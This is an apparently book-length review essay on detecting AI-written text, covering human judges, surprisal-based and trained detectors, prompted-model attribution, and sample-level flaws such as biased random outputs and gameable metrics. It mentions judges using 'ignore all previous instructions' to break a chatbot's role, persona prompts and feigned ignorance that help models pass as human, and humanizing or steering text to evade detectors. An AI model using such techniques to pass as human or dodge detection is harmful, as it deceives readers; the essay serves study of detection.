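In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to sort tweets into human and AI-generated. For one group, the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o. For the other, they came from a version the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 2,000 real tweets. Readers were right 61.2% of the time with the standard model and 53.9% with the fine-tuned one.

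The participants expected AI tweets to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. These signs worked for the standard model, which used far more emojis than people and somewhat more hashtags. The fine-tuned model used about as many emojis as people and fewer hashtags, so a reader who took hashtags as a sign of AI would have tended to mistake human tweets for AI ones. A program trained on examples from the fine-tuned model could still tell its tweets from human ones, classifying 71.6% correctly.

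Some participants were hardly reading. Dawkins and colleagues had planted two texts obviously written by a model, one beginning "As an AI assistant", and 94 of the 250 participants labelled at least one of them human-written. The reported accuracies exclude these people, but other experiments with paid volunteers may include many like them.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human-written news articles from those written by six models, including quite small ones. People who said they knew the subject did better, but the correlation was 0.35, so self-reported knowledge accounts for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

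Experienced professionals don't seem to recognise model text reliably either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, by Karakash and colleagues, eight spine surgery faculty and fellows read personal statements from applicants and could not tell which ones an AI had written. Eight readers are too few to establish much, but these results agree with the larger experiments.

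People who know how models write are the exception. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to label 300 non-fiction articles and explain each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was right on 299 of the 300 articles, without any training or feedback, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to hide their origin. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but they also noticed more complex features.

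There is some evidence that informed readers can still recognise newer model text. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half written by people and half by Claude, without knowing the proportions. The reader got 108 right and mistook six of each kind for the other. For half of the Claude texts, the prompt set out the argument structure that introductions usually follow. The reader recognised all 30 of these, but only 24 of the 30 written from a basic prompt. Asking a model to follow a human pattern can evidently make its text easier to recognise, although results from one reader can't show how common this is.

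### Questions and cues

In the five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk about jobs or daily activities, and half included questions about opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

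The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried an instruction like "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a model drop its role. This fits Kevin Lacker's 2020 advice to ask nonsense questions. But few judges tried these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

In the Finnish games, language was the least reliable clue. When judges relied on wording, grammar or typos, their share of wrong choices was 35 percentage points higher than their share of right ones. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person in 23 rounds and were correct in only 2. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, and decided that the person had written the answer with a missing comma and a colloquial verb, rather than the one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Segersven and Henttonen note that language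 had been the most reliable clue in earlier games, where people imitated members of other social groups.

Judges did better when they relied on personal memories and tastes, where right choices led wrong ones by 14 points, or on their knowledge of what language models can and can't do, where the lead was 29 points. The second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. All these categories are rough, because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the rounds. Still, the results suggest that judges can score near chance overall while using some cues that help and others that mislead.

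Judges' confidence was a poor guide to which cues worked. Finnish judges who used personal cues were less sure of their final verdicts, even though those cues helped. In the human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, judges who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly.

### Practice and pooled votes

Russell and colleagues found that frequent users of language models were excellent at recognising model text, whereas Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users did no better than others. The tasks were very different. Russell and colleagues' readers judged whole articles, and they used models specifically for writing, so they had seen many texts of the same kind. Jones and Bergen's judges read short chat messages from models told not to sound like an assistant, and people who can recognise a chatbot's essays may never have seen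 it use slang.

There is less evidence that practice during an experiment helps. The number of games a judge had played was related to accuracy among the Prolific participants but not among the students, and nobody received training with feedback. Judging too many texts in a row might even reduce accuracy. Loth and colleagues report that it fell after about 30 articles, but at most 43 of their 1,054 participants can have judged that many, assuming everyone judged at least one.

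A majority vote among good judges is more accurate than a single good judge. If five people are each right 93% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 99.7% of the time, the rate Russell's readers achieved. Five readers who are each right 61% of the time, like those who saw tweets from the standard GPT-4o, would be right only about 70% of the time by majority vote.

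But voting lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, judges were right in 27% of games. A majority of five such judges would be right only about 13% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. Longer conversations have the same drawback, since a judge who believes that only people use slang will become more certain of the wrong answer with each slang word the model uses.

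### What a pass leaves untested

A persona prompt doubled how often people judged GPT-4.5 to be human, but it didn't change the underlying model, correct its factual errors or improve its reasoning. A model can therefore become harder to recognise while keeping the same flaws.

Flaws can even help a model pass. The prompt in the Finnish test instructed the model not to try to seem intelligent or helpful, and allowed it to forget details, contradict itself a little and answer evasively, all of which would be flaws in an assistant. Jones and Bergen found that judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, so a model may have to feign ignorance to pass. If it then replies that it can't name a chess opening, the judge can't tell whether the ignorance is feigned or real.

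A witness can win some games with little ability. Judges picked ELIZA as the human about as often as they picked GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Some who picked ELIZA explained that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

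## What automatic detectors pick up in model text

Most people are poor at recognising model text, but the best automatic detectors catch nearly every text written entirely by a model and hardly ever flag one written by a person. They seem to do this mainly by recognising the style that assistants acquire in post-training. That style has little to do with whether a text is correct.

### Predictable words

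The oldest kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. It records each token's surprisal under the model, the quantity that log loss averages. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. The simplest detector flags a text if its average surprisal is low, on the theory that models choose likely words more consistently than people do. The scoring model need not be the one that wrote the text.

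A plain average of how predictable the words are can easily mislead. Legal boilerplate is predictable whoever writes it. And if someone asks a model for a story about a beekeeping astronaut, the story will contain words that are hard to predict without the request, which the detector doesn't have.

Two well-known detectors, DetectGPT (2023) and Binoculars (2024), are meant to correct for this. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and measures how far their probability falls below the original's. Almost any change to a model's own wording makes it less likely, while changes to a person's wording have a smaller effect on average. Binoculars uses two closely related models and divides the first model's surprisal at the text by its average surprisal at the words the second model would have predicted in the same places. The beekeeping astronaut raises both numbers, so the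 ratio can still be low if a model wrote the story.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) added a measure of how surprisal varies within a text. Four tokens with 3 bits each have the same average surprisal as three tokens with 1 bit and one with 9, but surprisal varies only in the second sequence. The paper's detector, DivEye, computes nine numbers for each text, including the mean and variance of surprisal and several measures of how it changes from one token to the next, and passes them to a small classifier. To check the idea, Basani and Chen used GPT-2, a much older model, to measure surprisal in 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on similar topics. Surprisal was lower on average in the GPT-4-Turbo essays and varied less.

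Basani and Chen say this happens because language models learn to make their text as likely as possible. But a model that learned to predict human text perfectly would, at temperature 1, choose unlikely words as often as people do. The lower surprisal may instead come from the sampling settings or from post-training.

In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven older detectors of this kind, including Binoculars and a faster version of DetectGPT, on models and subjects that were new to the detectors. The detectors performed poorly when judged by how many machine texts each one caught at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the measure that matters to a teacher who must avoid accusing an innocent student.

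### Learning from pairs

Pangram, a commercial detector, learns the difference between human and machine text from examples. Its developers collect human texts and have language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and at about the same length. Without this pairing, a classifier might label texts about football as human because many of its human examples came from a sports forum.

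The classifier is a neural network that gives a text a score. Training adjusts the network until its scores separate the human texts from their counterparts. The developers then run it on a large stock of human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags as machine-written, have models write counterparts to those, and train it again with these texts included.

Pangram labels long documents one stretch at a time. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used these labels to classify books as free of AI text if no stretches were flagged, and as having a substantial amount if more than 25% was flagged.

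Trained classifiers differ widely in accuracy. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two of them on 20,100 web pages from a control period, in which any flag was probably a mistake. A detector with openly available weights flagged 1,593 pages, or about 8%, while Pangram flagged 2. Pangram also caught 71% of machine text in languages other than English, compared with 36% for the open detector.

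### Asking a model who wrote it

The third method needs no special training. The user gives a general-purpose model a text and asks who wrote it. Earlier studies found this unreliable, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that the best models now match Pangram. They tested 72 models released by 13 developers between July 2024 and November 2026.

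Each model received a single text and the same prompt, with no internet access and no examples. The prompt had separate questions about who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose, because a person can write up a model's idea or ask a model to polish a draft. The model had to list its evidence with quotations, weigh it, and estimate the AI's share of the ideas and of the prose from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as AI.

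The texts came from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Because of the cost, only ten of the 72 models judged all 36,427 documents, but all 72 judged a sample of 860.

On the full set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts in which both the ideas and the prose came from a model. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts, but a difference of one text is too small to rank them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 99%, but each wrongly flagged roughly ten human texts.

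The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved implies that the total variation distance between human and model text in these collections is at least about 0.97. The documents averaged 751 words, and the distance would be much smaller for a single chat message.

Edited text was harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or reworked the prose, Carbon recognised the prose as AI in 81% of cases. But the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words, and many people would still call the result human writing. Pangram's definition of AI-edited text leaves out very light edits, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these documents.

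Prompted models have quickly become better at detection. For the sample of 860, Desai and colleagues measured how often each model correctly judged both whether the ideas were human or AI and whether the prose was, weighting the four possible combinations equally. A program that always answered "human" would score 25%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 27%, GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 59%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 91%.

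These scores closely follow general ability. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94. General ability may not be the cause, because more capable models also tend to be newer and so have probably seen more machine text in training. Desai and colleagues think this exposure helps, and cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026.

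Models might also do well because they had seen the test documents, which are mostly public. Desai and colleagues checked this by testing Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories published after both models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. They also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the best models were treating old dates as proof of a human author. This changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

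One of the authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free use of its products. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The result does not favor Pangram, since customers could get similar accuracy from Sol for $27 per 1,000 documents instead of $376. Desai and colleagues also cite a September 2026 evaluation by the testing company Vals AI, which found Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

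Unlike Pangram, a prompted model can give reasons. The models cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Earlier studies of AI writing had found the same traits. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Three of the best models agreed on who wrote the prose at least 96% of the time, but much less often on which evidence was decisive.

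### Naming the laboratory

If detectors recognised only traces common to all machine writing, they couldn't tell one developer's models from another's. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. They then asked five models to name the developer of the model that wrote each text, without giving them a list of options.

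Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of the texts by the other eight developers' models. Fable 5.2 did better, with nearly 100% for the first group and 35% for the second.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds because these detectors attribute too many texts to the big developers. Only 51% of the texts Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic, and 39% of those it attributed to OpenAI, were correctly attributed, because it also assigned many texts from smaller developers to these two companies. Opus 5.5 attributed texts to them even more often. It can distinguish texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from one another, but its answer is unreliable when a text's source is unknown.

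The models gave similar descriptions of each company's style. According to these descriptions, GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, use dry wit and end quietly. Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, and invent named sources and quotations in news articles. Most of these traits are a matter of taste, but the invented quotations are a flaw, which a reader could discover only by looking for the source.

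A company's style seems to carry over from one model to the next. Opus 5.5 identified the developers of Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it. It was much worse at naming the exact model, and so was Fable 5.2, which named the right one for only 1 of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The detectors usually named an older model from the same company instead.

Style may also pass from one company's models to another's. Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but it and two other detectors attributed nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. The detectors also found Claude's dry wit far more often in K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models. This fits distillation better than the alternative explanation that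 the detectors named a familiar company when they didn't recognise the writer.

Prompted models can identify people in the same way if they are familiar with those people's writing. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. The share was 76% when it rated itself very familiar with the reviewer, and zero when it wasn't familiar with the reviewer at all.

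### Whether newer models are harder to catch

Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that detection would get harder as models improved. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a small test of this. It ran Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 200 texts by three recent frontier models, because these might be harder to catch than texts by older models. Both detectors caught all 200 and flagged none of 200 human texts. The test gave no sign that newer models were harder to detect, though a detector that misses none of 200 texts could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

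The trend Desai and colleagues found concerns newer detectors, not newer writing models, but half of their 200 recent stories had prose by Opus 5.5 or Sol, both from September 2026. As a detector, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly in 98.7% of the 200 recent stories and 99.2% of the older fiction. Sol's accuracy was 96.5% on the recent stories and 98.1% on the older fiction. If the newest writing models are harder to catch, the difference in this test was small.

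Their test on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 was less reassuring. Pangram labelled 188 of the articles as AI. Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of these, but Carbon flagged only 78% and Opus 5.5 only 77%. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models may have written some of the articles. But nobody knows who wrote them, so Pangram may have mislabelled some, and journalists may have edited some of the machine text.

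How a user prompts a model may affect detection more than how new the model is. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author. The human passages it tested were by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all dated from before 2022, so a model almost certainly hadn't helped write them.

Properly testing whether newer models are harder to detect would require giving the same prompts to models from successive years and running one unchanged detector on their outputs. Existing comparisons only approximate this, but they suggest that a 2026 assistant writing in its usual style is still about as easy to detect as an older one.

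### What post-training adds

This is unsurprising because post-training rewards answers that raters find helpful, polished and well organised, whether or not a person would write that way.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave pairs of models the openings of human texts (scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news) to continue. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To keep length from affecting the result, they used only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

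Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models but only 9.2% of those by base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Models wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors must be responding to something that post-training adds.

The 9.2% figure doesn't establish that base models write like people. Anand and colleagues filtered out broken base-model text and used another model to pick the most coherent continuations, so the figure doesn't describe typical samples. The detectors were also probably trained mostly on text from assistants, since those are the models people use. They may miss base-model text because their training included little of it, and a detector trained on such text might do much better.

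Anand and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on any detector. They compared each continuation with a huge collection of public text from before 2023. For each word in the continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears somewhere in the collection. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

$$\rho_C(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

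Here $N$ is the number of words in the text $t$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the longest run of words that starts at word $i$ of the text and also appears in the collection $C$. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on marble", and the collection contains "the cat sat on" and "marble" but not "on marble". The runs starting at the five words have lengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the overlap density is 11/5, or 2.2. Anand and colleagues also calculated the share of words that fall within matching runs of at least ten words.

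On both measures and for all five kinds of text, human continuations overlapped most with the collection, those from base models less, and those from post-trained models least. So base-model text differs from human text, but less than post-trained text does.

Overlap is a rough guide to how human a text is. The collection may contain some of the human continuations, which would raise their overlap. A base model might also repeat passages it has memorised, which would raise its overlap without making its writing any more human. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that neither overlap nor detection rates fully measure human-likeness.

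The DivEye result fits the same explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is a post-trained model, and we would expect its surprisal to be low and even if post-training had taught it to prefer a few highly rated phrasings. But Basani and Chen didn't compare it with its base model, so we can't tell from their essays how much of the effect comes from post-training.

### False accusations

Early detectors often mistook plain English for machine writing. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording, as one might expect from writers with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich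 the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

The best detectors have improved greatly since then. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* notes that the version of Pangram released in May 2026 wrongly flags non-native writers less often than earlier versions did. Desai and colleagues' documents include 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram flagged none of the English human texts in their false-positive test. Schnell also cites a study of essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, which found no bias against non-native writers, but its detectors were designed for that exam and might do worse on other writing.

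The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* reports that the computer scientist Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined commercial detectors and judged them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts."

A detector's flags are also less reliable when machine text is rare. In Schnell's example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by a model, only about 16% of the flags were correct. If a model had written half of the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

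With a lower false-positive rate, a much larger share of a detector's flags would be right. At the rates Desai and colleagues measured, Carbon would flag 97 of the 100 machine essays and about one human essay, so 99% of its flags would be right. But Carbon flagged 0.5% of the recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. If those were all mistakes and the same rate applied to the essays, Carbon would wrongly flag about 50 human essays, and only 66% of its flags would be right.

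Machine text can be even rarer than in Schnell's example. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024 and found some AI text in 105 of them, or 0.3%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would have flagged about that many even if people had written every word. With a rate of 0.01%, only about three of the flags would be mistakes.

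### If developers trained for a human style

The evidence suggests that detectors mostly pick up the style of AI assistants, which varies by company. Developers could change that style by rewarding models for writing like particular people or by keeping them closer to the base model. Current detectors flag base models' text at low rates, which suggests that they would then miss many more texts. Paraphrasing, careful prompting and changes to a model's internal activations can already lower detection rates.

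Detectors could regain some accuracy by training on the new style. One program did so with tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which Dawkins and colleagues' readers could barely recognise as machine-written. It was still far less accurate than the best detectors are on ordinary assistant text, though the shortness of tweets may partly explain this.

A human style might not hide where the ideas came from, either. Desai and colleagues' documents include 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 49 of them, so it must have used something other than the model's wording. Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 15, and 50 stories from one collection are too few to show how well such detection works for other kinds of writing.

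If a model began to write more like a human but still invented quotations, readers who now check a text because it sounds like an AI assistant would have less reason to check the model's text.

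## Flaws that show only across many samples or in a model's probabilities

Some flaws don't show in any single text. A detector such as Pangram would miss them because it judges one text at a time, and so would a person reading one answer from a chatbot. For example, a model asked repeatedly to flip a fair coin might answer "heads" 70% of the time. Either answer is fine on its own, but each should come up about half the time.

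A tester can find the bias by asking the model for a coin flip many times and counting the heads. Ten answers are too few, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten flips about 17% of the time. The biased model will give about 28 heads in 40 answers, while a fair coin gives 28 or more less than 1% of the time. A tester who called a model biased after 25 or more heads in 40 answers would catch this one 88% of the time and wrongly flag a fair one 8% of the time.

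Anyone who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need the 40 answers, because the probability of "heads" as the first token is already 70%.

### Asking models for random answers

Real models often do worse than this imaginary one. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard probability distributions, such as the bell curve. They collected 1,000 numbers in two ways, either all in one response or one per request, with no memory shared between requests. They then tested whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. A perfect sampler would pass this test about 99% of the time.

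When the models wrote all the numbers in one response, the median model passed on one distribution out of 15, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none, and Llama 4 Scout passed on one.

With 1,000 numbers, a model can fail the test because of a small error, but many of the errors were large. One task was to simulate a biased coin that gives 1 in 70% of flips and 0 in the rest. On the distance measure that Zhao and colleagues used, a model that always answered 1 would score about 0.3, and five of the 11 models scored 0.32 when each flip was requested separately. These five had apparently answered 1 almost every time, which is the best guess for any single flip but doesn't reproduce the 70/30 split.

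An older experiment suggests that Zhao and colleagues go too far in concluding that current models lack a working internal sampler. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked base models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and read off the probability of every possible next number instead of collecting separate answers. The largest models came close to an even spread when the prompt contained enough example numbers. They did better this way than when they wrote a list, which is the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. Renda and colleagues also found that a model trained further to follow instructions had larger errors. So the failures in the 2026 audit may come partly from post-training, which rewards the best single answer, and partly from prompts that contained no examples. But Renda and colleagues' models did badly on the harder task of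 producing sentences from a tiny grammar in the right proportions.

A model can write a program that generates random numbers, but this helps less when the randomness has to be in the text itself. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. A single question whose answer is C is not flawed, but a student who always guessed C would pass many tests made of these questions.

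The models also had to write descriptions of a person in a coat that matched target shares for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although the prompt asked for seven equally common colours. None of the people in GPT-4o's 1,000 descriptions were Hispanic, when a fifth should have been.

### The same metaphor from many models

Models also repeat themselves when nobody has asked for randomness. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

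For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared only answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this correction.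 But neither team collected answers from people, whose mottos for a self-help page might also resemble one another.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the answers of 25 models formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many rarer ideas also appeared, such as a glacier and a candle. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors.

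They summarised the variety as an effective number of ideas:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. Two equally common ideas give 2, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 1.84. The 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor scored 1.86, so they were about as varied as that coin's flips. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example overstates how repetitive the models are in general.

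A teacher who reads one poem about the river of time may find it slightly clichéd. If 30 students each used one of these models to write a poem, about 24 of the poems would mention a river.

Changing the sampling rule didn't help much. When Jiang and colleagues tried a method designed to increase variety, 61% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success changing the prompt, which reliably made the answers more varied.

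### Comparing a model's texts with people's

Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to say how much sameness is too much. Two older measures include that comparison.

People who rate sentences one at a time can't notice a lack of variety. If a model can write only one sentence, and a person might write it, no rating of that sentence will reveal the problem. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) addresses this with a measure called HUSE. It estimates twice the error of the best possible detector, or 1 − TV, so a higher score means that the model writes more like people.

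The best detector needs only two numbers for each text, its probability for people and its probability for the model. The second can come directly from the model. To estimate the first, Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 online workers rate how typical each sentence was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each sentence $y$, written in response to a prompt $x$, then becomes a point with two coordinates:

$$\phi(x,y)=\left[\frac{\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)}{\text{length of }y},\ \text{average rating}\right]$$

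A simple classifier guesses who wrote each sentence from the 16 nearest points, and HUSE is twice its error rate. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a score for quality, HUSE-Q. Any further drop when the model's probabilities are added must come from a lack of variety, so the score for diversity is

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

Hashimoto and colleagues tested a model that wrote headlines for news stories. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7, HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so the headlines were nearly indistinguishable from human ones judging by the ratings alone. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, and HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Lowering the temperature had improved the typical headline by leaving out many of the headlines that people write. These figures are rough because they rest on 100 human and 100 machine sentences. HUSE can show that a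 model is bad but not that it is good, since a classifier with more information might find further differences.

HUSE requires human raters and access to the model's probabilities. MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced two years later, needs only samples. It covers two kinds of error. The model may write things that people wouldn't, or it may fail to write things that people would. A standard way to measure such errors is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

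$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If $P$ is human text and $Q$ is model text, this is large when the model rarely writes what people write. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ measures the opposite error. But if a model never writes about cricket, the divergence is infinite, however good the rest of its writing is. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare each source with a blend of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

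$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

Nobody can compute these sums over all possible texts, so in practice a program computes embeddings for a few thousand human and model texts, sorts them into clusters, and compares how many of each kind fall into each cluster. The result can depend heavily on the embedding. The comparison can also miss any difference between texts in the same cluster, so an article with the wrong date may well count the same as one with the right date.

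### A word list that scores like prose

Generative perplexity, a measure that takes fewer resources, uses a second language model to score the samples. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the log loss in nats, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Ordinary held-out perplexity measures how well the model under test predicts human text that wasn't in its training data. Generative perplexity instead measures how well the second model, usually GPT-2 Large, predicts the tested model's samples.

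Researchers adopted it for diffusion language models, which start with noise or blanks and refine all the words together instead of writing from left to right. Computing the exact probability that such a model produces a given text is generally infeasible, so held-out perplexity isn't available.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what goes wrong when the roles are reversed. For texts of $n$ tokens, the logarithms of the two scores are

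$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}=\frac{H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,R)}{n},\qquad \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{generative}}=\frac{H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\,|\,R)}{n}$$

Held-out perplexity measures how well the model under test predicts human text. The entropy of human text, meaning how varied it is, is the same for every model tested, so a model can lower its score only by matching human text better. Generative perplexity measures how well another model, such as GPT-2, predicts the text a generator writes. A generator can lower this score by writing the same things over and over, which reduces the entropy of its text. A program that always prints the one text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability would get the best possible score.

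Franca and Tong built four simple generators to show that this matters in practice. One repeatedly prints the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and between 19.3 and 110.5 for trained diffusion models. The list is probably easy for GPT-2 to predict because, after the first round, GPT-2 only has to copy. The list also scored higher than real text on the usual safeguard, a measure of how varied the words are within each sample, but it scored 0.004 out of 1 on MAUVE.

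A person would reject this list at a glance, so reading samples still catches some flaws that a statistic misses. But Franca and Tong point out that human ratings share a weakness with generative perplexity. If a generator's score is the average of ratings given to individual texts, no generator can score higher than one that prints the top-rated text every time. This is true whether the rater is a person, GPT-2 or a much better model.

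### Missing rare words

Some of these diffusion models have a flaw that readers and the usual scores would probably miss. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) studied continuous diffusion models, which work with embeddings and turn them into words only at the last step. They counted the words in 1,000 samples from each of three sizes of one such model, ELF, and compared the counts with those for human text from the same source.

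The largest ELF model used common words at almost exactly the human rate. But it used the rarest words, those that occur less than once in ten million words of English, at 0.30 times the human rate (0.26% of its text, compared with 0.86% of the human text). That is about one such word in a 500-word article by the model and four in a human article of the same length, and no reader would find an article suspicious for having only one. The largest model was no closer to the human rate for these words than the smallest, which has about a sixth as many parameters.

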